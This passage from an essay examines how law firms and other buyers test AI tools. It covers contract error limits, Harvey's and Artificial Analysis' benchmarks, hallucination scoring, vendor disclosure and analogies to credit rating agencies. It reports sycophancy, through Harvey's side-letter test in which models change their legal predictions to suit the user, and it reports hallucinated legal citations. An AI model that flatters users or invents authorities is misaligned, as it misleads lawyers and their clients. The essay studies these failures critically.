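An error limit in a contract needs careful drafting. Suppose the contract allows errors in up to 5% of answers, the tool's true rate is 4%, and the firm tests 200 new questions every quarter. The tool will exceed the limit by chance, with 11 or more errors, in about 18% of tests, and the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 55%. A vendor that does this calculation will probably refuse the term. If the limit applies to the year's 800 questions together, the chance that the tool will exceed it falls to about 7%.

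Notice of model changes matters because vendors often switch to new models within days of their release. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests by Legora, a legal AI company that competes with Harvey. The new model raised Legora's benchmark results by about 3% on average, but by nearly 40% on a task that involves checking company accounts against their supporting documents. Such a small average gain could hide losses on other tasks, so a firm should rerun its own questions after a change. It could also copy Legora's test of the accounts task. Legora planted four errors in the accounts and found that the new model caught all four and also got right every check that the old model had.

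A buyer that wants to publish its results should first check that the licence allows it. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without permission. These terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed Oracle. A similar clause in an AI licence would let a law firm act on its own test results but stop other firms from learning from them. The firm could ask the vendor to remove the clause, or offer the vendor a few weeks to respond before publication.

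*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which contractual audit rights achieved little because the systems were complicated and the vendors did not cooperate fully. The paper recommends contracts that limit disparities between groups and provide remedies when a system exceeds the limits. It also recommends that contracts require regular audits and disclosure about the training data, and include a right to retrain the model when circumstances change.

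### Finding a fault without being able to fix it

McConvey and colleagues studied a public college in Ontario that had bought software to predict which new students would not finish their courses. Advisers then contacted the students it flagged. The college could see the predictions but could not change how the software made them.

The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and treated it as a black box. They tried six methods for making its predictions fairer without changing the model, and measured the results on 42,138 students.

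The replica predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. Two of the six methods widened this gap because they treat the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. One of these methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students. This raised the share of struggling international students whom the system wrongly predicted would succeed from 56% to 77%, and advisers would have had no prompt to contact those students.

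Another method nearly removed a gap between men and women in how often the system recognised students who would succeed, but it did so by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling women the system missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. In what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre", a dashboard that showed only the first measure would make the system look fairer while advisers found fewer of the students who needed help.

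Local knowledge could help a little. When the researchers set one of the misdirected methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap between domestic and international students fell from 16 points to under 9. But the system then missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%.

The exact figures come from a replica of one college's system, so they do not measure any vendor's product. But other buyers face the same general problem. A hospital that can only move an alert threshold is in much the same position as the college, while one that can retrain Epic's second sepsis model has more power.

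### Buying a well-known name

Some buyers choose a tool for reasons other than its test results. In Asplund's interview, *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey*, an unnamed executive who evaluates AI tools said that clients had seen Harvey in the news and in sponsorship deals, and that this "has led clients to specifically request that we use it".

An AI-written summary above the interview goes further, saying that client pressure "overrides internal product evaluations", but the director did not use those words. The director described a review that usually takes about six months from the first demonstration to the start of a pilot and includes a full security check. The firm also surveys the pilot's users. It takes any faults they report to the vendor and drops the tool if the vendor cannot fix them.

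When Asplund asked which criteria mattered most, giving output quality as the first example, the director named the vendor's training for users first and then cost. The director may have taken quality for granted. Some of the firm's lawyers do try a tool on an old matter before using it on a live one, which is an informal version of a buyer-side test.

The interview also shows a weakness of asking users what they think. About half a dozen junior lawyers said they could not live without one tool, but they had stopped using it by the time the trial ended and the firm was ready to buy. Users can also miss a tool's errors.

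If clients' requests often decide a purchase, a vendor may gain more from sponsorship than from fixing a fault that only a careful test would find. One interview is not enough to show how often they do.

### How a test could change a tool

A buyer's test can improve an alignment property, such as a tool's tendency to admit when it doesn't know something, only if the buyer measures that property and acts on the result. The buyer also has to be important enough for the vendor to care, and the vendor has to be able to change the product or persuade the underlying model's developer to change the model.

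Many tests do not measure the right thing. Allens' marking scheme penalised invented cases only lightly, and Vincent AI lost marks in the February Vals study for refusing to answer when it lacked the data. A vendor aiming for a high score on these tests would have little reason to make its tool more cautious.

Buyers do not always act on their findings. Ontario's evaluators found errors in the work of every AI scribe they tested, but accuracy counted for little in the scoring, and the province approved the vendors anyway.

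Most buyers spend too little to have much influence over vendors. According to the summary of Asplund's interview, large firms tend to buy between 5 and 20 licences for a practice group instead of hundreds for the whole firm. Suppose a firm has 20 licences at $10,000 each a year, and a fault would cost the vendor $1 million to fix. The firm's $200,000 does not justify the work. For the fix to pay for itself within a year, five such firms would have to threaten to leave.

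A published test can influence many customers at once. Krishnan of Vals AI told Legal IT Insider that the Stanford study had left many law firms "very confused" and was limiting adoption. Krishnan sells testing, so this is not a neutral account. If the account is right, the study, which used about 200 questions, put more commercial pressure on the vendors than any single law firm could have.

The last difficulty is that the vendor may not control the model. Sacra reports that Harvey abandoned its own legal model after general models beat it on Harvey's benchmark. If a general model agrees too readily with users, Harvey has to work around the problem or ask the model's maker to fix it.

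Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) describes a test for sycophancy based on a side letter, an agreement that gives one investor in a fund special terms. The researchers asked models whether certain actions would entitle another investor to the same terms. They asked neutrally, then as the fund's manager hoping for a loophole, then as the investor hoping for the benefit. They counted a model as sycophantic if it changed its prediction to suit the user. Harvey used the results to build better safeguards, and it also works with model makers to improve their models for law. But it published no sycophancy scores, so buyers cannot tell how much the behaviour improved.

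Some model makers now sell to lawyers. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a legal version of GPT-6 Astra in September for law firms and legal software companies. A firm that buys directly from OpenAI can complain to the company that trains the model. But even a large law firm is a small customer for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

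### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey's newest benchmark tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole piece of legal work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 marking criteria. Each task gives the agent a short instruction and a set of documents, some of them irrelevant.

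In one task, a fictional company is for sale for $458 million. The agent has to find the contract clauses that take effect when the owner changes, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that identifying eight of ten risks does not make a report 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the price or surface after the sale. This standard is sensible for a final report but harsh for a first draft that a lawyer will review anyway. It also treats a formatting slip like a missed risk.

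All-or-nothing marking produces very low scores. The tasks have about 60 criteria each on average. If an agent had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of passing a task would be:

0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 10%

Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. It passed 27.1% of the tasks, the highest score. If missed criteria were independent of each other, the pass rate would have been about 10%, so the misses were probably concentrated in some of the tasks. Under the same assumption of independence, an agent would have to meet about 99.8% of the criteria to pass 90% of the tasks.

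Harvey itself published the first results in May. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of tasks, at about $51 and 22 minutes per task, and that GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average, and those that never reviewed their draft scored 1.2 points lower. The better agents may have been more likely to check, but a vendor could easily test whether telling an agent to check its draft raises its score.

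When Artificial Analysis launched its own version of the test in mid-2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 14.2%. The scores of 7.1%, 14.2% and 27.1% don't form a single trend, because the testers used different procedures and the tasks changed. According to Vals AI, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private set because no agent could meet them. Failing one criterion means failing the task, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, may have been impossible to pass before the change.

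### A check on hallucinations

The newest version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark comes closest to showing how users' wishes can reach a model maker. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* explains that Harvey studied which outputs lawyers preferred and found that hallucinations were a major factor. Artificial Analysis and Harvey then changed the scoring so that an agent's work gets no credit if it contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on an important point.

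These results from the start of December show how much the check matters:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other leading model, but it averaged more than 1.5 material hallucinations per task and finished tenth. Model makers that want a high rank now have a reason to reduce hallucinations as well as meet more criteria.

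There is no evidence yet that any model maker has responded to the check. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, but OpenAI had probably finished training it before the new scoring appeared. The lawyers' preferences reached the benchmark through studies that Harvey ran, so buyers whose needs differ from those of Harvey's customers had no say.

### Whose failures Harvey discloses

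The low scores from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark are useful, but they are mostly for models from other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The benchmark does not test the product that Harvey sells. Grupen and colleagues concluded from the first results that no single model was good enough for all legal work and that the best systems would combine several. That may be true, but the conclusion also suits Harvey, which builds its product on other companies' models.

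Harvey's choice of questions can have the same effect. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes a set of legal research problems that Harvey selected because leading models could not solve them, even with web search. Such problems are useful for measuring progress, but low scores on them do not show how often a model fails in ordinary research.

Harvey's published tests of its own product have been flattering. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024) reports that 0.2% of its assistant's sentences contained a hallucination, compared with 0.7% for Claude, 1.3% for ChatGPT and 1.9% for Gemini. The assistant wrote 1,688 sentences, so 0.2% is three or four of them. Harvey's definition of a hallucination also left out errors of reasoning, which accounted for many of the mistakes Westlaw's tool made in the Stanford study. De la Roche's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2025) describes a later test in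 which lawyers chose between answers from Harvey's assistant, its earlier versions and general models. The test showed which answers lawyers preferred, but not how often those answers were wrong.

Still, anyone can download Harvey's public tasks and run them on Harvey's product or a rival's. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey’s Launch of LAB* suggests that a law firm could ask each vendor for its scores in particular practice areas instead of relying on demonstrations. The firm should add its own tasks, because vendors can prepare for the public ones.

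### What Thomson Reuters counts as an error

In 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive used the word "hallucinations" to mean complete falsehoods. The company now looks for a wider range of errors. In August 2026 Alexander warned that a real case cited for the wrong point can be more dangerous than an invented one. Stanford HAI had made a similar argument two years earlier.

Thomson Reuters's benchmark now separates well-supported claims from those with no citation, faulty reasoning, an invented authority or the wrong source. It also separates passages that partly support a claim from those that don't support it at all. The Stanford team measured something similar. Alexander does not mention its study, and the company may have reached the same view independently. Buyers can now ask the company for figures on the errors its critics complained about.

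Alexander's article gives no rate for any of these errors. It reports that CoCounsel finished each of 50 tasks in under eight minutes, while a lawyer would take an estimated six hours on average. Attorneys judged CoCounsel's answer better than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. With only 50 tasks, the true share could be from about 26% to 52%.

A buyer would learn more from the other 60% or so, where CoCounsel's answers may have been nearly as good as the expert's, or some may have contained mistakes that would lose a case. Alexander also wrote that realistic tests make the differences between products clearer, but gave no results for any other product.

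### The Litig charter

Vendors could also agree to disclose the same kinds of information. Litig, a British group for people who work in legal technology, launched a transparency charter in October 2025 with input from more than 300 people at law firms, vendors, regulators and universities. The charter came with a standard form on which suppliers describe how they develop, test and maintain their products.

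Litig's register of signatories listed four organisations in May 2026. TrialView and unwildered had signed in October 2025, and Harvey and Jylo in December. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis were not on the list.

The form could save small firms from writing their own questions for vendors, but a signature does not guarantee useful answers. Kuehnert and colleagues found no performance results in more than half of the completed copies of the similar form they studied. A law firm should therefore read a signatory's completed form before giving it credit for signing.

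### Effects of an investor-paid rating agency

Credit ratings provide the closest evidence that a test paid for by buyers can change the behaviour of a tester paid by sellers. Egan-Jones, a rating agency, charges investors, unlike S&P, which charges the issuers it rates. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to rate it.

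S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes gave investors more information. S&P may have worried that investors would notice if its ratings looked too generous next to its rival's. The evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, because Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have started covering a company just as the company's finances became more closely watched for other reasons.

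The companies seem to have responded too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began to cover their companies. The effect was larger when issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their ratings. Coverage by S&P had no such effect.

Egan-Jones had this influence without being more accurate than S&P. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones. Fitch, which also charges issuers, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. A law firm's own test could similarly be useful even if the vendor has better engineers and more data, because the vendor knows that someone with different interests is checking.

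Law firms usually keep their results private. A vendor that does badly in one firm's test may lose that sale, but its other customers will not hear about it. Egan-Jones, by contrast, could influence S&P because its ratings reached investors who also used S&P's.

Wider sharing creates a different problem, because people who did not pay can benefit too. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which agencies paid by investors produce more accurate ratings but never dominate the market, partly because of this free-riding. In the model, the extra ratings also leave society worse off overall because they duplicate work. Law firms similarly duplicate work when they separately test the same tool.

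### What NIST's face recognition tests changed

NIST's face recognition tests avoid both problems, because a public agency runs them and publishes the results. Guha and colleagues report that the tests have shaped the market. NIST began by testing prototypes and added commercial products as the technology matured.

Accuracy improved greatly while NIST was testing. In 2018 the agency reported that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a large database, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010.

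But NIST credited the improvement largely to convolutional neural networks, a new technique that was transforming image recognition in general. Vendors would probably have adopted it eventually without the tests, but public rankings gave them a good reason to do so quickly, since any customer could see who had fallen behind.

### Why falling error rates do not show that buyers had an effect

The same difficulty applies to legal AI. According to Harvey, general models scored about 60% on its original BigLaw Bench in 2024 and about 90% by early 2026. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) gives one of the later scores, 89.22% for GPT-5. Law firms' tests of specialised legal tools are unlikely to have caused much of this improvement, because the models were general ones.

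A specialised tool built on these models would have improved even if its vendor had only replaced the old model. Suppose a legal tool's hallucination rate falls from 12% to 5% in a year, and the rate for the model inside it, tested alone, falls from 20% to 9%. Both rates have fallen by a little more than half, so the tool has improved about as much as we would expect from the better model alone. This is no evidence that pressure from customers added anything.

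A researcher could look for the effect of buyers' tests by comparing two behaviours in the same tools. Many buyers check for invented citations, for example, but fewer check whether a tool corrects a false assumption. If tools improved only on citations, buyers' tests might be part of the reason. But invented citations may also be easier to fix, because software can look up whether a case exists. Comparing vendors whose customers began testing at different times would be more convincing, as Xia did with companies that Egan-Jones began to cover at different times.

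Epic's sepsis model is probably the best example of a vendor responding to a buyer. A year after the Michigan study appeared, Epic dropped the billing-code definition that the researchers had criticised. But Epic may already have been working on the change, and other hospitals had found problems too.

### Harms to people who are not buying

Even if vendors did everything their buyers asked, the tools might not be safe for other people. Buyers pay to avoid their own losses, but a mistake may harm a patient, a borrower or the opposing side in a lawsuit.

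Suppose a bank earns $1,000 from each good loan and loses $20,000 on each default. A change to its lending software prevents one default but wrongly refuses ten good borrowers. The bank gains $10,000 and would call the change an improvement, even though ten people lose a loan they could have repaid.

Testers paid by buyers may share their customers' bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research suggesting that investor-paid ratings can lean towards what those investors prefer. Scrutiny by the rated company's own investors reduced this bias. Patients and borrowers rarely have the information to scrutinise an AI tool in this way.

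Liability and regulation bring the two sets of interests closer. A hospital that misses a diagnosis may have to compensate the patient, so it has a financial reason to look for omissions. Courts can punish a lawyer for citing an invented case, which also protects the opposing side and the judge. American law bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex, so a bank has good reason to test whether its software treats otherwise identical applicants differently.

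This protection is incomplete. Discrimination law does not help a borrower refused because the software misread an ordinary bank statement. SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, so it adds little pressure to test such tools. Rules on legal AI mostly apply to its users, so they affect vendors mainly through customers' demands.

Sometimes another organisation has an incentive to evaluate a tool when the buyer does not. A clinic may not want to know whether its AI scribe inflates bills, but the insurer that pays them does. The insurer could require an independent check of a sample of visits and recover the excess if the billing codes were too high.
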